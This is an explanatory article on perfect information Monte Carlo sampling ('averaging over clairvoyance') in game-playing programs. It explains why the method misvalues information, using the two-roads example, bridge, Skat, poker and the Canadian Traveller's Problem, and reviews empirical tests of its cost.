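# Averaging over clairvoyance: why sampling fully observable worlds misvalues information

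## The two roads and the method they test

Averaging over clairvoyance is a way for a computer program to choose a move under imperfect information, when it can't see some of the facts that affect the result, such as the other players' cards. The program generates many "worlds", which are complete versions of the hidden facts, each consistent with what it has observed so far. It works out how every available move would turn out in each world if everything were visible from then on, and picks the move with the best average result. Researchers mostly call the method perfect information Monte Carlo, or PIMC, because "Monte Carlo" is the usual name for calculation by random sampling. According to Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling*, it has produced expert-level players in bridge and the German card game Skat. However,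 the method misvalues information, and the best-known illustration of this flaw doesn't involve cards.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig (2021) illustrate averaging over clairvoyance in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence* with a traveller who faces the same two roads on three days. On day 1, Road A leads to a small heap of gold. Road B leads to a fork, and the traveller knows that the left branch ends at a bigger heap and that a bus runs over anyone who takes the right branch. On day 2, the bigger heap and the bus have changed places, and the traveller knows that too. On day 3, the traveller does not know which branch has the bigger heap and which has the bus.

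Most people need no arithmetic here. On the first two days the traveller should take Road B and turn toward the gold; on the third, Road A. To see what averaging recommends, let the small heap be worth 1, the bigger heap 2 and the bus −100, and let the two layouts of the fork be equally likely. (These values are for illustration and do not come from the textbook.)

| Layout of the fork | Road A | Road B, then left | Road B, then right | Road B, layout visible |
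|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heap left, bus right | 1 | 2 | −100 | 2 |
| Bus left, heap right | 1 | −100 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | −49 | −49 | 2 |

Averaging uses the last column. It treats day 3 as an even mixture of day 1 and day 2. The best continuation through Road B yields 2 on either of those days, so Road B scores 2 and Road A scores 1. But on day 3 the traveller has to choose a branch without knowing the layout. Going left is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49 on average, and so is going right or tossing a coin. A traveller who follows the method therefore scores 50 points less on average than one who takes Road A. Sampling more worlds would not help, because Road B scores 2 in every one of them.

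The 2 is what Road B would be worth to a clairvoyant, who would know the layout on reaching the fork. This is why the method is called averaging over clairvoyance.

### A deal as one big roll of the dice

The method developed in bridge, and following it requires only a few of the game's rules. Four players form two opposing partnerships, and each player receives 13 cards from a standard 52-card deck (Mind Matters, 2020). In each round, called a trick, one player leads a card and the others must play a card of the same suit if they have one. The highest card of that suit takes the trick, unless a player who has run out of the suit plays a trump, a card from a suit that outranks the others for that deal. In an auction before play, the winning side commits to a contract to take at least a stated number of the 13 tricks.

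One member of the winning side, the declarer, then plays both partners' cards. The partner's hand, called the dummy, lies face up on the table, so the declarer sees 26 cards. The other 26 are in two hidden hands of 13, and there are 10,400,600 ways to divide them.

In backgammon, the players roll dice every turn. Programs handle this by valuing a position before a roll as the average of the values of the positions that could follow, weighted by the probability of each roll. In a card game, all the luck comes in the deal, before anyone plays a card. Smaill (2008), in *Fundamentals of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from Edinburgh, likens the deal to "one big dice roll" at the start, and 2023 course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) still use the comparison. It suggests treating the deal as a single chance event at the top of a tree, with one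 branch for every possible deal. Below each branch is an ordinary game with nothing hidden, which a program can solve by minimax, the standard procedure in which each side always makes the move that is best for itself.

The comparison is half right. The deal settles all the luck, but backgammon players see the dice after rolling them, while bridge players see only part of the deal.

The two roads are a counterexample to a corollary that both sets of slides attach to the idea: if an action is optimal for all deals, it is optimal. Road B is the better road in each of the two layouts but a terrible choice on day 3. Smaill sets out the reasoning to overturn it, and the underlying intuition is called "WRONG" on a later slide.

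The example in between is a miniature card game without trumps, for two players named Max and Min. Max leads first, holding two sixes of different suits and the 8 and 7 of a third suit. Min holds the 9 and 3 of that third suit, a 2 of the fourth, and a 4 that matches the suit of one of Max's sixes. Suppose Max leads the 8. Min wins with the 9 and leads the 2, and Max, who has no card of that suit, must discard. If Max knows the suit of the 4, Max discards the six that does not match it, keeps the one that does, and finishes with two tricks out of four, an even result that counts as 0. If Max does not know the suit, Max has to guess which six to discard, and leading the 8 is worth −0.5.

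Max can avoid the guess by leading the two sixes first. Min has no card that beats either of them, so Max is certain to win two tricks. But when all the cards are visible, leading the 8 and leading the sixes each score 0 in both deals, so averaging does not rank the safe lead higher.

### The algorithm

The fullest early description of the method in working form is by Ginsberg (2001), in *GIB*, a paper about the bridge program of that name. To choose a card, the program goes through these steps:

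1. Deal the unseen cards at random many times, in ways consistent with the bidding and with every card played so far.
2. For each candidate card *m* and each sampled deal *d*, play *m* and then solve the rest of the deal with all four hands face up. Record the result as *s*(*m*, *d*).
3. For each candidate, add up *s*(*m*, *d*) over all the sampled deals.
4. Play the candidate with the highest total. At the next turn, start again with new deals.

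Step 2 is what bridge players call a "double-dummy" analysis, in which all four hands are visible. An exact calculation would analyze every possible deal and weight each result by the deal's probability. Random sampling does this weighting automatically if likelier deals are drawn more often. The bidding matters in step 1 because it affects which deals are likely. For example, a player who has bid strongly probably holds high cards. According to *Stochastic and Partially Observable Games*, an undated set of lecture slides, treating all deals as equally likely is fine for hearts or whist, but in bridge it ignores what the auction has revealed.

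Step 2 introduces clairvoyance, but only after the card the program is about to play. That card must be the same in every sampled deal, so it cannot depend on which hidden cards each defender holds. Every later card can differ from deal to deal, as if declarer could see all the hands. The defenders in these simulated continuations also play as if they could see everything.

Ginsberg gives an example in which declarer can make the contract only by dealing correctly with a missing queen, which either defender, West or East, is equally likely to hold. Line A works if West has the queen, and line B works if East has it. Line C postpones the guess, and line D works wherever the queen is. The program correctly scores A and B at one half and D as a sure thing. But it also scores C as a sure thing, the same error as with Road B, because in every sampled deal the queen's position is already known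 when the postponed guess comes. It then chooses between C and D at random. In real play, C is no better than A or B unless useful evidence turns up before the guess.

Serious programs use this method mostly because games with nothing hidden are much easier to solve. Ginsberg's solver could finish a full 52-card deal after examining 18,000 positions on average, which took about a second on the machines of the day. It used partition search, which stores results for whole sets of positions instead of one position at a time. If the analysis of a deal proves that the exact ranks of the jacks and lower cards never mattered, the stored result also covers every deal in which each player holds the same higher cards and the same number of cards in every suit.

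At one second each, solving all 10,400,600 layouts to choose one card would take about 120 days. GIB usually sampled 50, which would take less than a minute. (The slides by Smaill and from UMBC both give 100, which Ginsberg used in a test with extra computing time.) Each deal also becomes quicker to solve as fewer cards remain.

The alternative to averaging over clairvoyance is to look for a good plan, a full rule for acting that depends only on what the player will have observed by each point. This was far from feasible for whole card games. Long and colleagues count about 6.35 × 10¹¹ hands that a single bridge player can receive. That number alone was close to the limit of what the best equilibrium-finding algorithm of 2010 could handle, even before counting the opponents' cards or the possible lines of play. For Skat, which has only 32 cards, they estimate at least 1.5 × 10¹⁴ information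 sets, groups of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart and so must treat the same way. A programmer who averages over clairvoyance can skip nearly all of this. The program accounts for the hidden cards only in step 1, when it deals them at random. The rest is ordinary game search of the kind that chess programmers had been refining for decades.

### Levy, GIB and the textbook

David Levy, a chess master and writer on computer games, proposed the method for bridge in 1989. Ginsberg credits him with the idea but says he does not seem to have noticed its problems, and that nobody had used it in a competitive program before GIB.

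Bridge programs of the time mostly tried to play as people do. They classified each deal by the technique it called for, such as a finesse (an attempt to win a trick with a card while a higher one is still out) or a squeeze (forcing an opponent to discard a card they need), and then applied that technique. Bob Hamman, a seven-time winner of the world team championship, said in 1994 that the programs "would have to improve to be hopeless." In 1998 Ginsberg introduced GIB, which instead used brute-force search over sampled deals. Its card play reached roughly the level of a human expert, and by the time Ginsberg described it in print, every competing program had adopted similar methods.

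Ginsberg acknowledged the flaw. He explains in the paper that the method never recommends a play to gain information, because the analysis assumes that the information will be available by the next decision anyway. He credits this criticism to other researchers, including Daphne Koller, Ian Frank and David Basin. He eventually gave GIB a different technique for declarer's play but kept the original method for the defenders.

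Russell and Norvig illustrate the same criticism for students in their textbook, first published in 1995, and their wording has changed over the years. The second edition, as quoted by Long and colleagues, calls the method "averaging over clairvoyancy" and says it suggests a course of action that "no sane person would follow". The prizes have also changed, though the bus has not. In Smaill's slides, which accompany the games chapter of the edition then in use, Road A leads to a small heap of gold pieces and the good branch of the fork leads to a mound of jewels. *Stochastic and Partially Observable Games*, whose headings match the chapter in the fourth edition (2020), uses "clairvoyance" instead of "clairvoyancy" and has one pot of gold against two. The newer prizes make a clearer example because readers can compare their values directly.

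The objection has also stayed the same in substance. The newer slides attribute the mistake to the method's neglect of the belief state that results from each action, meaning the worlds a player still considers possible and their probabilities. They also list kinds of play that such a program will never choose on purpose: gathering knowledge, hiding it from an opponent, passing it to a partner, and bluffing. They still say that the method can be effective with some adjustment. Long and colleagues defend it more strongly. They accept the textbook's criticism as technically correct, but point out that several programs using the approach had come near human strength, which should not happen if it were fundamentally wrong.

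## Why the average is wrong: the theoretical case

The traveller's mistake on day 3 follows from an inequality that holds whenever a player must act without knowing which world is the real one. Take a player with no opponent. Let *p*(*w*) be the probability of world *w*, and let *V*(*π*, *w*) be the result of following plan *π* in that world. A plan may depend only on what the player will have observed, so it prescribes the same action in any two worlds that look alike so far. Then:

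> average over *w* of [the best *V*(*π*, *w*) of any plan] ≥ the best, over all plans, of [the average of *V*(*π*, *w*) over *w*]

A clairvoyant can pick a new plan for each world and so gets the average of each world's best payoff, but a real player has to choose one plan for all the worlds and can get at most the highest average payoff that any single plan achieves.

Let *π*\* be the plan with the best average. In any world, *π*\* does no better than the best plan for that world, because *π*\* is one of the candidates. Multiplying both results by *p*(*w*) and summing over all worlds gives the inequality, with the total for *π*\* on the right and the total for the best plans on the left. The two sides are equal only if a single plan is best in every world that has a positive probability.

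To compare moves, we apply the inequality to the plans that begin with a particular move *m*. The left side is then the clairvoyant score *C*(*m*), and the right side is the true value *T*(*m*). Averaging over clairvoyance calculates *C*(*m*), but the player needs *T*(*m*). The gap *G*(*m*) = *C*(*m*) − *T*(*m*) is never negative. It is a value of information, because it measures how much the player's prospects would improve if someone revealed the world for free immediately after the move. The gap is 0 for Road A and 2 − (−49) = 51 for Road B.

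Sampling introduces a separate error. A program that samples 50 deals only estimates *C*(*m*), and the typical error in that estimate halves each time the number of deals quadruples. But the estimate converges to *C*(*m*), not *T*(*m*). Frank and Basin (1996) argued this point in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* against earlier work on bridge, which had suggested that a statistically significant subset of the possible card distributions would be enough. They concluded that such methods must play suboptimally, in theory and in practice.

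### When the gap changes the move

A program can overvalue every move and still choose the right one. Suppose that move *a* is truly better than move *b*. The program prefers *b* only if *C*(*b*) is greater than *C*(*a*), which means that

> *G*(*b*) − *G*(*a*) > *T*(*a*) − *T*(*b*)

Averaging picks the wrong option only when the difference between the gaps exceeds the real difference in value. With the two roads, the difference between the gaps is 51, which just exceeds the real difference of 50. If Road A led to a heap worth 3, averaging would give Road A a score of 3 and Road B a score of 2, and the traveller would take Road A and live, even though Road B would still be overvalued by 51 points. By the same formula, a player who follows the method can never lose more than the difference between the gaps.

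Long and colleagues make a similar point with a small game tree in which the player has two moves. After the first, the player can win in either of two worlds, but only by making a different choice in each. The second wins in both worlds. Averaging rates the two moves equally, so it may pick the wrong one. If the second move instead loses in both worlds, averaging correctly picks the first but still overestimates its value.

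The gap disappears if every hidden fact will come to light before the player's next choice, because a plan can then prescribe a different action for each world, just as a clairvoyant would. This is why Road B really is worth 2 when the layout is visible at the fork. The gap is also zero if the player has no choices left after this one. A traveller already at the fork would therefore get the correct score of −49 for each branch, but would have already chosen the road. Finally, the gap is zero if the hidden facts make no difference to how the player should continue. Most card games fall in between. In bridge, each card played narrows down the possible deals, while in poker a bet does not directly reveal any cards.

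### Optimal in every deal

The two roads example shows that an action optimal for all deals is not necessarily optimal, though the claim that it must be sounds undeniable. In *Game playing*, a set of slides for the textbook's games chapter, the claim has an asterisk pointing to a correction near the end. Smaill's version lacks the asterisk, so students see the claim stated as fact and don't reach the correction until eight slides later.

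The claim resembles the sure-thing principle, a respected rule of decision theory that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in the 1950s. If a person would prefer one act to another after learning that an event will happen, and also after learning that it will not, then they should prefer that act without knowing whether the event will happen. The traveller seems to break this rule by preferring Road B when told the layout, whichever it is, but Road A when not told.

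There is no violation, because "Road B" stands for two different plans, one that then goes left and one that then goes right. Going left beats Road A in one layout and is fatal in the other, and going right has the opposite results. Neither plan beats Road A in both layouts, so the principle does not apply. "Take Road B and turn toward the gold" would beat Road A in both, but the traveller cannot carry out that plan on day 3.

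The slides' claim becomes true if "plan" replaces "action". A plan that is best in every deal also has the best average, and in that case the two sides of the inequality are equal.

### What a signpost is worth

If a signpost at the fork shows which branch has the bigger heap, the traveller can take Road B and collect 2. Without the signpost, the best choice is Road A, which is worth 1. The signpost is therefore worth 2 − 1 = 1, and a sensible traveller would pay up to that much for it.

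Averaging over clairvoyance gives Road B a score of 2 with or without the signpost, so it values the signpost at 0. If a local offers to put one up for 0.5, the method scores accepting at 1.5 and refusing at 2, so the traveller refuses, takes Road B and can expect −49. Accepting would have left the traveller with 1.5.

The method gives a low score to guessing immediately, but it scores any delay as if the traveller would learn the answer in the meantime. Suppose the traveller at the fork can go left, go right, pay 0.5 to uncover a signpost, or sit on a bench for a while at no cost. Left and right each score −49, and uncovering the signpost scores 1.5. The bench scores 2, because in each sampled world the traveller gets up knowing where the gold is. The traveller therefore sits down, learns nothing, and faces the same scores at the next decision.

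Two other planning methods make the same assumption. One is the QMDP approximation, which is used when a robot is unsure of its own position or surroundings. For each state the robot might be in, QMDP calculates how well every action would turn out if the state were visible from the next step onward, and averages these values over the robot's belief state. A robot that relies on QMDP has no reason to make a detour past a landmark just to find out where it is.

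Hindsight optimization, used in automated planning, applies the same idea to events that have not happened yet. The planner samples complete sequences of future chance events, finds the best plan for each as if the sequence were known in advance, and averages the results. This method would overvalue playing roulette, because in every sampled future the gambler already knows where the ball will land. Long and colleagues point out that a game in which both players lack the same facts amounts to a game with nothing hidden and some chance events still to come. Averaging can therefore misvalue a game even when neither player has private information, if it treats the outcomes of those events as known too early.

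### The missing queen again

Bridge has an example similar to the bench. In *The αµ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge*, Cazenave and Ventos reproduce a deal in which declarer has the ace, 9, 8 and 6 of spades and the dummy has the king, jack, 10 and 7. Between them, the two hands also hold the ace, king and queen of each of the other suits, which provide nine tricks. To take all 13, declarer must win four spade tricks without losing one to the missing queen.

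Declarer can lead a spade toward the dummy and play the jack, which works if West has the queen. Or declarer can lead the jack from the dummy and let it run, which works if East has it. These are lines A and B in Ginsberg's example. Line C is to play something else first. Line D, when a deal offers one, succeeds wherever the queen is. With 1 for making the contract and 0 for failing, the inequality accounts for all four scores:

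| Line | West has the queen | East has the queen | Clairvoyant score | True value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: play West for the queen | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B: play East for the queen | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C: guess later, with no new evidence | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D: succeed either way | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gap for line C exactly offsets its lower true value, so C and D tie. A program that breaks the tie at random makes the contract three times out of four, when it could have made it every time. Even a slight bonus for C, such as an occasional extra trick, would make the program choose C, the worse line.

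Postponing the guess can be good play. If declarer first takes winners in the other suits, the cards the defenders play may show how the spades are divided. If West turns out to have started with four of the five missing spades, the chance that West has the queen is 4 in 5. But line C scores 1 whether or not the delay produces any evidence, so the program gives useful and useless delays the same score. Ginsberg observes that a program that keeps deferring decisions may gain some information by accident, though generally far less than it could by deliberate search.

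Storing the set of deals in which declarer can succeed from each position, instead of a number, does not solve the problem. Ginsberg considers a search that does this. When declarer has a choice, the search takes the union of the sets for the available moves. Line C leads to a choice between "deals where West has the queen" and "deals where East has the queen". The union is every deal, the same as for line D. Ginsberg proves that this procedure always finds the deals declarer could win with all the cards visible, and remarks that this is "in some sense exactly what we wanted *not* to prove." The union lets declarer make one choice in some deals and the opposite choice in others, even though no real declarer could tell those deals apart.

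### Strategy fusion and non-locality

Researchers call this error strategy fusion. It means crediting a player with different actions in worlds that the player cannot tell apart. It is one of the two problems that Frank and Basin identified, and it explains Road B, the bench and line C. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024), in *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, say that a policy creates strategy fusion if it prescribes different behavior at two positions in the same information set. They measure the amount of fusion by counting the sets where this happens, which is convenient for proofs but doesn't measure the stakes. The road story has only one such set, the fork, and the count would still be one if less were at stake there.

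The other problem, non-locality, arises mainly because other players know things too. In a game with nothing hidden, the value of a position depends only on what can happen from there on. When facts are hidden, it can also depend on branches the players did not take. Long and colleagues give a simple case. One player knows which of two worlds is real and can win at once in world 1. So if the other player gets a turn, the real world must be world 2. A program that samples both worlds equally does not make this inference and moves at random.

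Cazenave and Ventos use a tree with three equally likely worlds to show a subtler case. Max does not know which world is real, but Min does. They write the results as lists, so [1 0 0] means Max wins in world 1 and loses in worlds 2 and 3. Max moves first and can go to position *b* or *c*. At *c*, Max loses in every world. At *b*, Min moves to either *d* or *e*, and then Max moves again. The best Max can do at *e* is [1 0 0]. At *d*, moving left gives [1 0 0] and moving right gives [0 1 1].

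Considered alone, *d* is easy. Moving right wins in two worlds out of three and moving left in only one. But Min chooses whether the game gets there:

| Max's plan at *d* | Result if Min goes to *d* | Result if Min goes to *e* | Result when Min chooses for each world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | [1 0 0] | [1 0 0] | [1 0 0] |
| Right | [0 1 1] | [1 0 0] | [0 0 0] |

If Max plans to go right, Min goes to *d* in world 1 and to *e* in the other two worlds, and Max always loses. If Max plans to go left, Max wins in world 1 whatever Min does. Moving right looks attractive because of its wins in the other two worlds, but Min has no reason to go to *d* in those worlds, and Max can see that only by looking at *e*.

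Cazenave and Ventos use the tree to show that removing strategy fusion is not enough. A search that makes Max choose the same move in all three worlds, but picks the best average at each position separately, moves right at *d*. It therefore values *b* at [0 0 0] and does not prefer it to *c*. Ordinary averaging over clairvoyance gives *b* the correct score of 1/3, because a clairvoyant Max wins in world 1 and Min can prevent a win in the other two. Max therefore goes to *b*. But if Min then goes to *d*, the program samples the three worlds equally, moves right and loses in world 1. Against a Min who expects this, Max's chance of winning falls from 1/3 to 0.

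A program can recover some of the lost inferences by weighting its samples. If West doesn't play the king of a suit when playing it would usually have been right, Ginsberg's program GIB gives less weight to deals in which West holds that king. This weighting uses evidence from moves already made. In the simulated continuations, the players draw no such inferences because they can already see all the cards.

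### Clairvoyant partners and opponents

For the same reason, the method places no value on controlling what other players know. The simulated opponents and partner have already seen the player's cards, so the player has nothing to hide or communicate. In bridge, for example, a defender who plays an unnecessarily high card often means to show an even number of cards in that suit. If the high card and a low one lead to the same number of tricks with all hands visible, the program scores them equally and may send its partner a false message by choosing between them at random. Ginsberg notes that the simulations GIB uses for bidding similarly ignore what a bid reveals, whereas human experts often avoid a bid that would tell the opponents too much.

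Bluffing fares worse, because it usually costs something. In *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, Koller and Pfeffer describe a three-card version of poker, with cards numbered 1 to 3. Two players each put in a dollar and receive a card. The first player can bet another dollar or pass, then the second player has the same choice. If the first player passes and the second bets, the first gets another chance to bet. If both bet or both pass, the higher card takes the pot. If only one bets, that player wins the other's dollar.

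Suppose that the first player has the 1. In every sampled deal the opponent has a higher card, can see the 1 and responds to a bet by betting too. Betting therefore scores −2 and passing scores −1, so a player who averages never bluffs with the 1. A real opponent holding the 2 cannot tell whether the bettor has the 1 or the 3, and might well pass. If the first player bets only with the 3, the bet reveals the card. Koller and Pfeffer explain that the only way to keep an opponent guessing is to randomize, and cite a proof from 1950 that optimal play in this small game is randomized.

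Clairvoyant opponents can also make a score too low. Arjonilla and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player can leave with a penalty of 0.6 or stay and play. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The second player knows that the first has chosen to play, but not whether the choice was rock, paper or scissors. If both choose at random, playing is worth 0 on average, so the first player should stay. In the simulated game, however, the second player sees the first player's choice and always has a winning reply, so rock, paper and scissors all score −1. The method therefore selects leaving, and would do so for any penalty below 1.

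The inequality at the start of this section does not rule this out, because it concerns only the player's own clairvoyance, which can never lower a score. The opponent's clairvoyance can lower it, so when both are present the total error may go in either direction. If the real opponent does know everything, the proof still works with *V*(*π*, *w*) as the result of plan *π* in world *w* against the best possible defence, and the method can again err only by being too optimistic.

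Bridge analysts usually make that assumption about the defenders, and Ginsberg gives three reasons why it is reasonable. The side with more high cards tends to win the auction, which leaves the defenders with fewer, so each defender can predict the other's hand more accurately than declarer can. The defenders can also signal to each other. In records of human play, defenders make fewer mistakes than declarers from the fourth trick onward, as judged with all the cards visible. Ginsberg accepts that declarer sometimes needs to exploit the defenders' uncertainty, but regards such deals as exceptions.

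## What the error costs in play: tests of the unmodified method

The inequality shows that averaging over clairvoyance can go wrong, but not how often it does or how much it loses. Traps as bad as Road B can't be common in bridge or skat, because programs with this flaw have played both games at expert level.

### GIB against set problems and people

Ginsberg tested GIB's card play when it still relied on plain averaging. One test used Bridge Master, a commercial program with 180 declarer problems, 36 at each of five levels of difficulty. Each problem contains a lesson, and if the player goes wrong, Bridge Master rearranges the defenders' cards where necessary to make the contract fail. GIB had 90 seconds to play each deal and sampled at most 50 layouts per decision. Ginsberg gave the same problems to an established rival, Bridge Baron, with ten seconds per card.

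| Level | Solved by GIB | Solved by Bridge Baron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 16 |
| 2 | 23 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 21 | 1 |
| 5 | 13 | 4 |
| All 180 problems (totals as published) | 100 | 33 |

Some of GIB's mistakes came from failing to gather information, but most came from failing to combine chances. A good declarer who has two or three ways to make a contract looks for an order of play that keeps all of them available. GIB's search gave such an order no extra value, because all the cards are visible in each sampled deal and the search can simply pick the way that works. Ginsberg blames such problems for the drop in GIB's score at levels 2 and 3. The harder levels typically involve complex endgame positions, which suit an exact search, and GIB did better again on them. It also found a maneuver that was new to the bridge literature.

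Clairvoyance doesn't explain all the failures. GIB solved 16 more problems when Ginsberg gave it up to 100 seconds per card, 100 sampled deals instead of 50, and handwritten explanations of the opponents' bids and opening leads. The three changes seemed to help about equally.

These results earned GIB an invitation to a contest at the 1998 world championships in France, where the problems were similar but much harder. It joined a field of 34 of the world's best card players, who each faced twelve deals over two days. GIB was leading at the halfway point, but played poorly on the second day and finished twelfth. The human players had 90 minutes per deal, while GIB took about ten minutes and sampled 500 layouts per decision. Earlier tests had shown little or no benefit from giving it more time.

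Set problems are a severe test of this flaw. Many have one line that always works and others that only appear to work, and a lucky guess gets no credit if the hidden cards can be rearranged to defeat it. In ordinary play, a declarer who postpones a guess about a queen still gets it right half the time, and on many deals the best play is obvious or the choice makes no difference. Ginsberg used set problems because they reward good play more reliably than random deals do, but he warned that they might not be representative. They also leave out bidding and defense.

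For ordinary deals, Ginsberg used records from world and national championships. At each trick, he counted how often a human declarer turned a makeable contract into a hopeless one, judged with all the cards visible, and did the same for a large sample of deals that GIB had played against itself. The two error rates were similar throughout the deal. This measure includes failures to gather information, because they lead to wrong guesses later. But it slightly favors GIB, since it leaves out the benefit of setting the defenders a difficult problem, which human declarers often try to do.

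### Which games punish averaging

Nobody can calculate perfect play for a whole deal of bridge, so these tests could only compare GIB with other imperfect players. Long and colleagues instead built artificial games small enough to solve. Two players take turns choosing left or right, for eight moves in all. Each player's private information can take eight forms, which makes 64 possible worlds. The winner scores 1 and the loser −1. The researchers varied three properties:

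- Leaf correlation is the probability that the last choice makes no difference, because both options lead to the same result.
- Bias is the probability that, when both options do lead to the same result, it is a win for the first player.
- The disambiguation factor measures how fast a player's information sets shrink. At 0, the players never learn anything directly about each other's private information. At 1, they learn everything at once.

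The tests used 10,000 generated games for each combination of settings. The averaging player played each game twice, once from each side, against an equilibrium strategy. Two strategies are in equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average if the players swap sides.

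Averaging did worst when leaf correlation was low, meaning that late choices still decided the result. The fork on Road B is an extreme case. Long and colleagues suggest that in such games the critical decision always appears to lie ahead when the method is used, so the early moves seem not to matter. *Search, Inference and Opponent Modelling in an Expert-Caliber Skat Player* (Long, 2011) includes charts of the same results, in which the worst average loss is only about 0.2 points per game, equivalent to winning 40% of games instead of 50%. A player who moved at random lost up to about 0.9 points per game.

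Bias had only a small effect. Averaging lost most when the disambiguation factor was in the middle of its range. When players learn very little, even a random player does fairly well against an equilibrium strategy, because skill can achieve little. When they learn nearly everything early, averaging soon becomes ordinary search with nothing hidden, which it does perfectly.

The researchers estimated the same properties in real card games by playing random cards and examining positions near the end. They used 10,000 deals for each of the three main types of skat game and 3,000 deals of hearts. Leaf correlation was between 0.8 and nearly 1, so the last real choice seldom changed the result. The disambiguation factor was about 0.6, because every card played rules out many layouts. In artificial games with similar settings, averaging lost about 0.1 points per game to the equilibrium player and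 did about 0.4 better than random play. For the card games, these figures are only an estimate by analogy, since a skat deal is far larger than the artificial games, which had eight moves and two options per move.

Long and colleagues examined Kuhn poker, the three-card game that Koller and Pfeffer describe. It has a leaf correlation of 0.5 and a disambiguation factor of 0, since nobody shows a card before the betting ends. Averaging should do badly under these conditions. The table gives the method's average winnings in bets per game.

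| Seat | Value under perfect play | Averaging against an equilibrium opponent | Averaging against an opponent who exploits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to act | −0.056 | −0.056 | −0.083 |
| Second to act | 0.056 | 0.056 | −0.166 |

The averaging player lost nothing against the equilibrium opponent. An equilibrium strategy protects its user but isn't designed to exploit the other side's mistakes, and in this game any player who avoids clearly inferior actions can match it. An opponent who knew how the averaging player behaved did much better, taking an extra 0.22 bets per game from it in the second seat.

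This makes the results from the artificial games less reassuring, because the opponent there was also an equilibrium player. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a player who set out to exploit averaging might win much more. But the skat program Kermit, which chose its cards by averaging, had played over 354,000 games on a public server by June 2011, and Long reports that no human player seemed to have found a way to exploit it significantly. Kermit also played competitively against two members of a Canadian team that had won the skat world championships. However, it had help from inferences about the hidden cards and from a bidding system learned from human games.

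### The last three tricks of skat

Long and colleagues also measured the loss in skat directly, in positions small enough to solve. In skat, a soloist plays against two opponents. Each player is dealt ten cards, and two more are set aside. In about 15% of the human games in their records, the result was still undecided with three tricks to go. They took 3,000 of these positions and compared averaging with a near-equilibrium solution. Both methods treated all layouts consistent with the known facts as equally likely.

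Averaging lost 0.42 tournament points per unresolved deal. If it loses nothing in the other 85% of deals, where the result is already settled, its mean loss is 0.063 points per deal, or about 11 points over the 180 deals each player plays in a typical tournament. The standard deviation of a player's total is 778 points, so the error would hardly ever decide who wins.

Luck on that scale would also hide many real differences in skill, so it helps to compare the loss with the gaps between players. Skat players usually quote their scores per list of 36 deals. In online games, Kermit averaged 1,209 points and XSkat, an older program, averaged 592 at the same tables. The endgame error loses about 2 points per list, compared with that gap of 617.

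These figures cover only the last three tricks, and the solution method is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium with three players. Long considers the case where averaging loses 0.42 points on every full deal, or 15 points per list. He calls that loss modest but admits that the extrapolation is "a big assumption". The true loss could be larger, because earlier in the deal more cards are hidden and players have more guesses left to make.

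Long also describes an endgame that averaging misjudges. The soloist holds the ace of diamonds, the ten of clubs and the ten of spades, must discard one of them, and then needs to win both remaining tricks without trumps. The next player has the aces of clubs and spades. The soloist should discard a ten and lead the ace of diamonds. The opponent must then discard an ace without knowing which ten the soloist kept, and will choose wrongly half the time. When a program analyzes this layout with the cards visible, the opponent always keeps the right ace, so every lead appears to lose. The program may then lead the ten, which does lose.

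Kermit handles this case by trying to collect as many card points as possible even when the game looks lost. But Long describes another position where this approach makes the program give up its only chance of winning.

### A traveller without an opponent

The Canadian Traveller's Problem tests averaging without clairvoyant opponents. A traveller has a map and wants to reach a destination with as little travel as possible, but snow may have blocked some of the roads. The traveller knows the probability that each road is blocked, but finds out whether it is only on reaching one end of it. Roads don't open or close during the trip.

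Eyerich, Keller and Helmert (2010), in *High-Quality Policies for the Canadian Traveler's Problem*, compared five ways to choose a route. One was hindsight optimization, which they note is another name for averaging over clairvoyance. They tested each method on ten random maps with 20 locations and ten with 50, making 1,000 trips per map. The sampling-based methods ran 10,000 simulations per estimate.

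| Method | How it judges a route | Average cost, 20 locations | Average cost, 50 locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Assumes that every uncertain road is open | 186.5 | 303.7 |
| Hindsight optimization | Samples the weather and averages the shortest open routes | 165.7 | 275.4 |
| Optimistic rollout | Samples the weather and averages the trips an optimist would really make | 162.2 | 259.5 |
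| Blind UCT | Simulates trips by a traveller who sees only nearby roads, and increasingly favors choices that turned out cheap | 185.9 | 392.1 |
| Optimistic UCT | Does the same, with early guidance from the optimist's estimates | 155.4 | 244.7 |

Hindsight optimization was clearly better than optimism, reducing travel costs by 11% on the small maps and 9% on the large ones. But its travel costs were 7% higher than those of optimistic UCT on the small maps and 13% higher on the large ones. The error may add even more than this, since optimistic UCT doesn't necessarily find the best policy in 10,000 simulations. Hindsight optimization also did worse than optimism on four of the twenty maps, though on some of these the difference was within the margin of error.

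More sampling didn't close the gap. On one large map, the researchers varied the number of simulations from 10 to 100,000. Hindsight optimization improved little beyond about 1,000, while optimistic UCT kept improving. They also proved that both versions of UCT approach the best possible policy as the number of simulations grows, and that hindsight optimization is not guaranteed to.

One example is a gentler version of the two roads, in which the traveller can undo the mistake. A direct road costs 100 and a route through another town costs 90. A third road costs 10 and leads to a junction with three onward routes, each costing 60 and each with an even chance of a blockage at the far end. At least one of the three is open with probability 7/8, and a clairvoyant would know which. Hindsight optimization therefore estimates the cost of going through the junction at about 75 and sends the traveller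 there. On arrival, the traveller still doesn't know which route is open, so the method now has them turn back and take the route through the town. The trip costs 110, but taking the town route from the start would have cost 90.

### Recent tests and current programs

Two studies from 2026 tested related methods in other card games. In one of them, *Valet*, Goadrich, Morenville and Piette ran a program on 21 traditional games. At each decision, it sampled ten worlds and searched each one separately. Its opponents played at random, which is a low bar. It did better than a random player in every game except Cuckoo, but only barely in Go Fish and Crazy Eights. The researchers suspect this is because the sampling ignored what players had revealed by their earlier actions.

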